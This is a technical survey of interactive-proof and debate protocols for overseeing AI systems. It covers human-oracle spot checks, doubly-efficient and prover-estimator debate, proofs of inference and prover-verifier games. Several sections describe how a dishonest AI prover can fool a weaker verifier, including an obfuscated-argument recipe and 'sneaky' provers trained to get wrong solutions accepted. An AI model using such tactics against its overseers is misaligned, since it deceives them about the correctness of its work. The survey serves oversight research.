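These theorems let the honest prover query the oracle as often as the computation requires. If the lawyer has to give the prover all 10,000 answers, the protocol saves no human work, so an AI system would have to predict them. A system that mispredicts 1% of the answers passes 100 checks only 37% of the time, and one that mispredicts 0.1% passes 90% of the time. The verifier could instead allow up to ten disagreements in 1,000 checks. The system with 0.1% errors would then almost always pass, while a list with more than 2% wrong answers would pass at most about 1% of the time. Robustness ensures that the honest prover's few mistakes do not change the result.

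### Restricting the oracle instead

The other protocol works for computations that are not robust, but it assumes the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O that the verifier can query at any field element. The prover fits a polynomial G through the questions, so that G(i) is the i-th question, and computes F(t) = O(G(t)), so that F(i) is the i-th answer. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle at G(u) to check that the answer is F(u).

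Suppose O(x) = x² + 1 and the questions are 3 and 5. Then G(t) = 2t + 1 and F(t) = 4t² + 4t + 2, which gives the answers 10 and 26. To change the second answer to 27, a cheating prover could commit to 4t² + 5t + 1. This differs from F by t − 1, so the two agree only at t = 1, and a check at a random u almost always detects the lie.

For 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F can agree with O(G(t)) at no more than a million points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that a random point is one of these is below 1 in 10³². But the honest prover may have to query the oracle a million times to construct F, a hundred times as often as the computation itself does.

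A lawyer cannot answer the verifier's single question, because the answer, G(u), is a random field element. Chen and colleagues suggest databases such as the web as a possible application, since any table of answers has a low-degree extension. But someone the verifier trusts must then evaluate the extension at a random point, and that value depends on every entry in the database. Chen and colleagues call the protocol a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

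In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) assume instead that the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover can then prove that it holds a complete record of the computation in which every signature is valid, so the verifier doesn't need to query the oracle. This works for every computation, robust or not, but the verifier has to trust the signer. If the signer is a person, that person must also make and sign all 10,000 judgments. Signatures therefore suit cases where the judgments already exist and many verifiers want to rely on them.

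Signatures also allow data to stay confidential. Suppose a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Without signatures, the verifier has to request at least one test itself, which reveals the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues proved that for some computations with a random oracle, every protocol requires the verifier to query the oracle itself, even if the verifier is allowed to do more work than the computation takes.

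### One bad passage

Robustness is a poor fit for claims that begin with "for every". Take the claim that all 10,000 passages are acceptable. If exactly one passage is bad, the claim is false, but changing the answer about that passage makes it true. The evaluation is therefore ε-robust only if ε is below 1/ℓ, here 1/10,000, which allows no wrong answers. Chen and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs because the condition is then empty. In the argument protocol, 2/ε would come to more than 20,000 questions, over twice as many as asking about every passage once.

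With 100 questions, the verifier misses a single bad passage 99% of the time. The contract example requires every passage to be correct, but spot checks can support only the claim that at most about 2% of the passages are bad. That may be enough for a training label, though not for a contract in which one bad clause could give away the company.

Threshold claims have the same weakness when the count is close to the threshold. If 8,995 of a contract's 10,000 passages are acceptable, the claim "At least 90% of the passages are acceptable" is false, but changing five answers would make it true. The protocol is reliable for such claims only if borderline contracts never occur, or if nobody minds how it decides them.

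Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy does not make the claim about all passages robust, because even if 101 people judge each passage, changing 51 of the 1,010,000 answers is enough to hide a bad passage. The argument protocol would need about 40,000 questions, four times as many as asking one person about each passage.

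Asking questions about groups of passages spreads the effect of a single flaw. If each question covers 200 passages, and every passage appears in 2% of the questions, one bad passage changes 2% of the answers. But someone must read 20,000 passages to answer 100 such questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalize when redundancy works.

The claim "There is a bad passage" is just as fragile, but the prover can point to the passage, and the verifier has to ask only one question. With alternating quantifiers, neither approach keeps the number of questions small. In a game where two players take turns making a total of k binary moves, a person judges each of the 2ᵏ possible final positions. Any one strategy for either player can lead to only 2^(k/2) of these positions. If the person judges all of them to be wins for that player, the player can win the game whatever the other judgments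 are. Changing at most 2^(k/2) answers is therefore always enough to reverse the result, so ε must be below 2^(−k/2).

The spot checks then require more than 2^(k/2) questions. The prover could instead present a complete winning strategy and let the verifier ask about every final position it can lead to, which takes exactly 2^(k/2) questions. For 20 moves this means 1,024 questions, and the number doubles with every two additional moves. Robustness therefore does not reduce the number of questions for the alternating claims that made Shamir's theorem remarkable, at least when a person has to judge each line of play separately.

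### Errors that people share

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers means little. But human mistakes and the prover's lies count toward the same limit on wrong answers. If the evaluation tolerates 2% wrong answers and lawyers misjudge 1% of the passages, it can tolerate only 1% more from lies, and the number of checks in the argument protocol doubles to 200. If lawyers misjudge more than 2%, the protocol guarantees nothing about whether the contract is really acceptable.

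Spot checks do not detect these mistakes, because the verifier compares the prover's answers with those of the same lawyers. A majority vote helps only if people err independently. If three people each misjudge 10% of the passages, their majority is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all misjudge the same passages. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

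The error rate also depends on who writes the passages. Lawyers who misjudge 1% of the passages in ordinary contracts may do much worse on contracts from a system trained to win their approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes this problem for AI-generated safety research, where optimization pressure shifts mistakes toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An average error rate measured on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to ε.

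*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) studied debates whose outcome has to withstand an ε fraction of human errors. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment, since many of the relevant questions have no known correct answers. Protocols with a single prover face the same difficulty. Developers can measure how often lawyers disagree, but this does not reveal errors they all make.

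## Debate between two provers

In a debate, Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and a verifier weaker than either decides who has won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, with a person as the verifier. Debate uses a second prover instead of polynomials, so it works even for claims that depend on human judgment. It can also greatly reduce an honest prover's work, but the verifier relies on Bob to expose a false claim.

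### Playing the formula

The provers can play the game that a quantified formula describes. Alice sets the "there exists" variables, Bob sets the "for all" variables, and the verifier evaluates the formula once at the end. With perfect play, the prover who is right always wins. Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. It can't decide problems outside PSPACE, since a program can search the tree of all possible debates in polynomial memory.

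Debate still works with an oracle because the variables only take the values 0 and 1. The verifier only needs the oracle's answers to real questions, such as O(0, 1), and never a value such as O(5, 7).

Debate can even settle the claim that Chang and colleagues used against single-prover proofs. Suppose Alice says that an odd number of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions have the answer "yes". She then states whether the count in each half of the questions is odd or even. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks such a half. They repeat this on that half until, after 100 rounds, one question remains, and the verifier asks it. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting primes.

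### One line of play

Counting is still hard work for the debaters, because an honest Alice has to know the count for every half she describes. For alternating claims she may need to know much less. Consider the formula

∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ … ∀xₙ ∃yₙ (every yᵢ differs from xᵢ) OR ψ

where ψ is any formula in the variables from x₂ onwards. Alice can win by always choosing the opposite of Bob's last bit, whatever ψ is. With n = 30, she applies this rule 30 times and the debate is over.

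An honest prover in Shen's protocol may know the same rule, but the rule is not enough to compute its messages. The first message is the constant 1. The second describes "there is y₁" for an arbitrary field element X in place of x₁, and this mixes the results of good and bad replies. After the bad reply y₁ = x₁, the formula can be true only through ψ. The honest second message is therefore

- 1, if ∀x₂ ∃y₂ … ∀xₙ ∃yₙ ψ is true;
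- 1 − X + X², if it is false.

To send the right message, the prover has to decide ψ, an arbitrary quantified formula with 58 variables that has nothing to do with why the original claim is true. Checking every assignment would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ evaluations. In a debate, Alice never has to consider ψ, because her opponent can test only the replies she makes.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but a single game between strong players gives evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the final score.

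### When Bob has to find the flaw

A debate exposes a false claim only if Bob finds the moves that refute it, whereas in sum-check the verifier's random points expose it without anyone's help. Suppose a formula is false, but at each of Bob's 30 turns only one of his two moves lets him still win. If he guesses, he wins with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, and otherwise the verifier accepts Alice's false claim. Shen's protocol accepts a false formula of this size with probability around 3 in 10²⁶, even if only the prover knows anything about it.

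The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, so this difficulty does not arise. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Accuracy was 74.4% if the lying program did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The debaters searched 10,000 continuations before each move and could not fake a pixel, so they played almost perfectly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about debaters that cannot find the best reply.

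### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The claim concerns a program that runs for T steps, some of which ask a person for a judgment. In the simplest version:

1. Alice runs the program and writes down the result of every step, predicting the person's answers.
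2. Bob runs it too. If he disagrees, he points to a step that does not follow from the earlier ones.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If it is a human judgment, the verifier asks the person.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by comparing her record with his own. If all her steps are right, no accusation can succeed. The honest prover needs O(T log T) time, and the number of human judgments does not depend on T.

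This protocol works where spot checks failed, on a contract with a single bad passage. Bob reads all 10,000 passages and points to the bad one, so the lawyer has to judge only that passage. The protocol saves the lawyer's time but not Bob's, and it assumes that Bob can predict the lawyer's answers.

The verifier must be able to look up single entries in Alice's record without reading all of it. If it can't, Alice can state the program's memory at the midpoint and let Bob choose which half to examine. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains. For a program that runs for T steps with S bits of memory, the verifier then needs time of order S log T.

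In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how little the verifier has to read. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The verifier reads the 20 bits of Bob's answer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits in total. The paper also shows that reading O(log n) bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE when the debaters argue about the verifier's own computation in the same way. That result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

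People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also has a version for uncertain judgments. Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", for example that three quarters of raters would find a study flawed. Each debater then picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines which answer the program receives. Neither debater can control the result, because the fractional part is random if either number is. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the verifier asks raters.

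The number of raters depends on the program's sensitivity K. A program has sensitivity K if the probability of its output must shift by less than Kδ whenever every answer's probability shifts by at most δ. The verifier needs a number of answers proportional to K², which does not grow with T if K is fixed. But even with K = 1, checking a single disputed judgment would take about 20 million answers under the constants in the published protocol.

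Doubly-efficient debate covers claims that a person could check by reading a complete record of polynomial length. Alice may also supply her own solution, such as a research plan, if she can write out a full argument for it. General alternating claims are not covered, because even a short winning rule may have no short proof that it always wins.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debaters could handle longer arguments if they only had to unfold the part in dispute, but the debater challenging the argument has to know which part to dispute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible with an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters know contains an error that neither can locate.

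Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a number is prime. The number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and neither debater can factor it, though a fast test shows that it is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but he cannot tell which without knowing something about the factor. If he guesses a range each round and Alice divides it into ten again, they reach a single number after about 300 rounds. The chance that this number is the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

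Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that the fast test has a much simpler proof. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, where they found obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In their recipe, the liar starts with a wrong answer, finds a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, assumes it, and uses it to support the answer. The liar repeats this many times. Some of these assumptions will be false, and together they can support almost anything, but the liar does not know which ones are false.

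An honest argument can look much the same, since it may also be long and a single error may be enough to ruin it. If Bob says "there is probably a mistake, but I can't find it", the judge cannot tell whether he is right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, one can essentially trust only claims in the class MA. Such claims have short certificates that a randomized verifier can check, so debate loses most of its advantage over written proofs.

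### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely it is to be in each place, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high or too low, or does not bet. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
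2. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new estimate for the current claim.
3. Alice wins or loses the difference between the old and the new estimate, depending on whether she named the right direction.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

After the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

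In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each a probability of 10%. When Alice divides one of those ranges into ten, he gives each part 1%, then 0.1% at the next division, and so on. These estimates are consistent, and Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot expect to make money from any bet against him.

Bob can also use this tactic against a correct proof. Suppose Alice presents one with 100,000 steps. Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 1 in 100,000 probability of being the wrong one. His claim about the proof is false, but his estimate for any single step is almost right, so Alice can win very little from him.

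To rule this out, honest arguments have to be *stable*. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and every such distribution. A small ρ means that many subclaims have to be wrong before the conclusion fails:

| Conclusion | Answers to the subclaims | Errors that change it | Smallest ρ |
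|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support a theory | 66 yes, 33 no | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers support a theory | 50 yes, 49 no | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 passages are acceptable | 99 yes | 1 | 99 |

If Alice can give an argument with d levels that is ρ-stable throughout and can answer all its subclaims, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and has many subclaims that nobody can answer. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting claims, and it will reject a true claim whose only known arguments are unstable.

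The size of this Bob is of order

q · 2³q · n · d²/η², where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q,

counting each use of one of Alice's own abilities as a single step. Here η is the payoff that a lying Alice may still collect, so it has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1). With q = 10, d = 5 and ρ = 4, guaranteeing correct answers about 90% of the time gives a bound of roughly 10²² · n steps, ignoring constants. The complete argument has only 100,000 subclaims at the bottom level. As d grows, the bound can fall below the cost of examining all of them only if q is greater than ρ².

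The proof does not provide a practical way to find Bob either. Its procedure starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. It then repeatedly finds a test by which Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the truth and corrects the estimates, until no such test remains. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished Bob is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure cannot be run. Their theorem shows that a suitable opponent exists, and they leave finding one to training.

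The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. A July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The problem in those examples is to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one that needs every step to be right, and the stability condition excludes the honest one. She thought most of what debaters know might still be supported by stable arguments, and Irving agreed that this needed experiments.

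### Letting Bob choose at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ for these answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each answer matters to the conclusion, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

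Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a theory, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of her 66 "yes" answers must then be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false answer could change the majority, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

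The chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level and at least 1/ρᵈ over all d levels. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 this is 1 in 1,024, so about 7,000 repetitions catch a false claim with probability 99.9%. Each repetition takes one human judgment. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at every level, checking the full argument would take more than nine billion judgments.

This guarantee holds for each individual claim, while the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds on average over many claims. Bob also follows the same instructions against every Alice, so no one has to construct a special opponent for each liar. Chen and colleagues' spot checks concern a related class of claims. If changing up to 2% of the answers never changes a result, then ρ is at most 50 for that result.

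Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. Some arguments with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels require a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. This count includes the questions Bob answers himself by predicting the person, so the result does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob checks every step.

In a game with k alternating binary moves, Alice can show that she wins by having one move that works at each of her turns, so ρ is 1 there. She has to beat both of Bob's possible moves at each of his turns, so ρ is 2 there. If Bob chooses at random, he catches a false claim with probability as low as 2^(−k/2). Catching it reliably can then take exponentially many games, just as spot checks take exponential work for such games, whereas a Bob who knows the refutation needs only one game.

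### Equal ability and an honest side

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable systems with proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. They doubt that these conditions are realistic and worry most about whether one system will be truthful.

Irving and colleagues anticipated parts of this objection. In their setup, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The researchers expect training to produce honesty, because a liar loses whenever the other debater can refute the lie. This reply depends on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which obfuscated arguments directly challenge. Training might also fail to stabilize. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins.

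One proposal is to use the same neural network for both debaters so that neither is stronger, but two copies of a network are likely to miss the same flaws. Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to argue in ways that Bob cannot counter, and the guarantee for prover–estimator debate no longer holds.

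The objection about equal ability is weaker against the other two protocols. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side beats any liar as long as it can run the program and predict human judgments. Bob needs even less in Li and colleagues' protocol, where he has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion but doesn't have to know whether any of them is true. A verifier with enough time for the calculation could choose the subclaims itself. It would then not need Bob as a second honest system, but it would have no one to show it where the flaw is.

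## What a bounded AI system can prove about moves and counter-moves

An AI system may claim that a chess position is won, or that a program withstands every attack of a certain type. Both are alternating claims, since they are true only if there is an answer to whatever the opponent does. What the system can prove depends on how it reached its conclusion. It may have searched every line of play to some depth, found a formal proof, or relied on a neural network's trained judgment.

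### A completed search

Suppose the system has searched six moves ahead, three by each player, in a game with 30 possible moves at every turn. There are 30⁶ = 729 million such lines of play. A scoring function labels each final position as a win for either the first player or the second.

Give a position the value 1 if the player to move can force a win, and 0 otherwise. That player fails only if all 30 moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If v₁, …, v₃₀ are the values of those positions, then

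value = 1 − v₁v₂…v₃₀

The formula is the same for both players, so the alternation becomes arithmetic. Once the final positions are scored, evaluating the whole tree takes 728,999,999 multiplications and about 25 million subtractions.

The GKR protocol suits this problem because the circuit is shallow and every line of play goes through the same steps. Multiplying 30 numbers in pairs takes five layers, and the subtraction takes two more. Suppose playing a move takes another 10 layers and scoring takes 40, with about 1,000 gates per layer for each line of play. The circuit then has about 7 × 10¹³ gates, and the honest prover needs at least 20 hours at a billion gates per second. The verifier needs only the starting position, since the circuit computes all the others.

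| Moves searched | Lines of play | Layers | Numbers the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.3 × 10⁸ | 142 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 176 | 62,000 |
| 80 | 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸ | 1,400 | 4 million |

Adding two moves multiplies the prover's work by about 1,000 but lengthens the conversation by only about half. At 80 moves, the length of an ordinary chess game, the verifier would still receive only about 50 megabytes. The verifier could handle 80 alternations, but no prover could search a tree that large. Counting the won final positions would take the prover about as long, even though it involves no alternation.

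A prover that has a winning strategy can do much less work. The strategy needs only one move at each of the first player's turns, so it consists of 1 + 30 + 900 = 931 moves and leads to 27,000 final positions. The prover can send the 931 moves, and the verifier can check the 27,000 positions itself or have the prover check them with GKR. Good search programs save work in the same way, because they stop examining a position once they find one winning move. A proof about the full tree would lose this saving. For 80 moves, however, even a winning strategy leads to about 10⁵⁹ final positions.

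Scoring functions usually produce numbers instead of wins and losses. The system can then prove, for example, that the first player can force a score of at least 35 but not 36. If the scores come from a neural network with rounded arithmetic, the version of GKR in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* could cover the network's additions and multiplications. Its prover takes on the order of S log S operations for a circuit of S gates, and the precision that guarantees soundness grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. Rounding could still change the result for a position whose score is right at the threshold.

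The proof covers the search exactly as the system ran it, including the scoring function. Suppose the sixth move is a queen capturing a defended pawn. A scoring function that only counts pieces puts the second player a pawn ahead, although the first player can take the queen on the next move. The verifier would accept a valid proof of that score even though the score is a poor evaluation of the position.

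The list of moves is also part of the claim. If a system proves that a program withstands every sequence of six attacks from a list of 30, the proof does not cover an attacker with a 31st method. If a person has to judge each final position, the limits on proofs with human oracles apply, however fast the prover is.

### A short formal proof

Some games are far too large to search but still have a simple proof of who wins. In one such game, two players start with two heaps of 10¹⁰⁰ stones each. They take turns removing one or more stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. There are about 10²⁰⁰ possible positions, but the second player can always win by copying the first player's move in the other heap. Each reply makes the heaps equal again, so the second player always has a move.

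In a debate, Alice could win with this copying rule alone. A single prover also has to show that the rule never fails, which here takes a short induction on the number of stones.

This does not contradict the hardness of PSPACE, which concerns methods that must handle every quantified formula. A particular formula may have a short proof even if most formulas of the same length have none. Given such a proof, the verifier doesn't need to flip coins or question the prover, because it can run a proof checker such as Lean to test whether every step follows from the earlier ones.

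Much of mathematics consists of claims that alternate between "for every" and "there exists" over infinitely many cases. The unit distance conjecture, for example, is the claim that for every ε > 0, any n points in the plane have at most n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. Disproving it requires finding an ε > 0 such that for every N, some set of more than N points breaks the bound, and no search could try every N.

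A group of mathematicians examined a disproof that appeared in 2026. Shu and colleagues cite this examination as an example of people checking what language-model agents find in frontier mathematics. They also cite an OpenAI result verified in Lean.

Their own benchmark contains 24 smaller tasks in which an agent's work must pass Lean, the program verifier Dafny or a DRAT proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 on average and GPT-5.6 Terra about 12. Practice with interactive proofs seems to help. On an enlarged set of 48 such tasks, Terra's success rate was 36% with a generic study guide and 51% with one Sol wrote after working through the benchmark's other proof tasks.

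A true claim may have no short proof, and an AI system may fail to find one that exists. The formal statement may also differ from what the user wants to know. Lean can check a proof that a program withstands every attack in a mathematical model, but people have to decide whether the model includes the attacks that matter.

### A trained judgment with no search behind it

A neural network may evaluate a position once and rate White's chance of winning at 83%, with no search or formal argument to support the number. The system can still use GKR or sum-check to give a *proof of inference*, which shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input.

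Such a proof protects a customer whose provider might substitute a cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether the model is right. If a model judges 90% of positions correctly, a tenth of its valid proofs accompany wrong judgments, and nothing in the proofs shows which ones. Unless the customer fixes the wording, a provider could also ask the model the same question in 100 different ways and prove only the run whose answer it likes.

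Until recently, proofs of inference took a lot of computation. *DiFR* (2025) calls them impractical for production. It reports that zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and it quotes an estimate that a text of 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, would take 18 days.

That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token. But *Sable* (2026) converts the same measurement to 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, so the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. A transformer can recompute its predictions for every position of a finished text in a single pass. Proving the finished text would therefore take about 13 minutes, plus 16 minutes to commit to the model's weights.

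*Sable*'s own prover takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 30 to 50 seconds for 2,000 tokens. Some of the improvement over zkLLM is due to a faster graphics processor, and *Sable*, unlike zkLLM, does not keep the weights secret. FlashProve, another recent system, does keep them secret and takes a similar time per active parameter on a much larger model.

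*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds reported proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across very different systems, while verification takes milliseconds to seconds. Only two of these systems have reported times for running the model without a proof, and for them proving is 10 to 1,000 times slower. Proving is slower still on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens for GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads.

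Checking only part of the computation takes much less work. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the values in the network and then reveals those along one path. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, but the client had to download 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the layers and includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Such samples can miss a change that affects only a few neurons or layers.

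Proving time also matters for searches that use a network as their scoring function. If *Sable*'s rate carried over to a small network with 10 million parameters, proving one score would take about 5 microseconds. Proving the scores of all 729 million final positions in the six-move search would then take an hour or more, while proving those of the 27,000 positions in a winning strategy would take less than a second. The verifier would know that the system had applied the network correctly to each of these positions, but would still have to trust that the network's scores were accurate.

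### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove to a verifier that its answer is right, however it computed that answer. The verifier is a fixed program with the classical soundness guarantee. The model is *β-self-proving* if it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β, averaged over questions from a given distribution.

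The experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide this combination, so none can be larger than 6. Two numbers are therefore enough to prove that every other common divisor is smaller, and the verifier can never accept a wrong answer.

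Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which computes the divisor and the two numbers in the proof. The model also proved answers that take more steps than its training examples showed, so it did more than copy those steps.

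Learning from accepted proofs requires someone to produce them. If the honest prover is efficient, as in GKR, researchers can run it. For quantified formulas in general, the honest prover may take exponential time, so this works only for small formulas. Researchers can also work backwards by choosing a proof and constructing a problem that it solves, but the model may then learn patterns of the construction instead of a general method.

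Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples. The model tries to convince the verifier and learns from the attempts that succeed, so it must already succeed sometimes, which is difficult in long protocols. In a GKR proof with 4,000 rounds, a model that gets each message right 99.9% of the time completes the proof in fewer than 2% of attempts.

An agent that can write code can program the honest prover instead of producing every message itself. Tools make a large difference even for single-message proofs. In an experiment by Shu and colleagues with 18 such tasks, Sol solved 12 with tools and 2 without, while Terra solved 10 with tools and 2 without.

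### Verifiers that also have to learn

A fixed verifier requires a formal definition of a correct answer. Other researchers train the verifier as well, which allows less formal tasks but weakens the guarantee.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained two models on school mathematics problems. In each round, a small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth as much computation as training the prover.

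Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's work as training went on. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, the contractors did worse over training, and the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

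Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. To separate the two goals, they trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a prover trained by a method similar to the earlier one reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover did not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

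In both studies, the prover sends a single message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the two models exchange several messages. They define a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds. Its approximate equilibria are exactly the valid interactive proofs, provided both sides are judged by their worst case over all inputs. But training uses a limited set of examples and may not reach an equilibrium.

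The experiments used programs, half of which contained a small inserted bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Conversation with one or two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, but this gain depends on the training method. A modified training scheme made the verifier trained alone much more accurate and had only a small effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols. It also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts, whichever protocol the verifier used.

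*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether earlier work limits false acceptance for every possible prover or only the average error over a set of tasks. Amit and colleagues' verifier meets the stronger standard. Experiments on the trained verifiers measure only their performance on test problems and against the attacks the researchers tried, so these verifiers may still fail against a better sneaky prover.

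### What a failed proof means

In a classical interactive proof, the honest prover proves any true claim with probability at least 2/3, so the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is below 1 in 3 billion. If we knew the prover was the honest one, 20 failures in a row would be overwhelming evidence that the claim is false.

An AI system's success rate is an average over claims, so it does not guarantee success on any particular claim. A system that proves 96% of true claims may fail on the other 4% every time, so repeated attempts may not help. The average also applies only to claims like those in the test. A model trained on numbers up to 10,000 may prove nothing about larger ones, although its verifier remains just as reliable.

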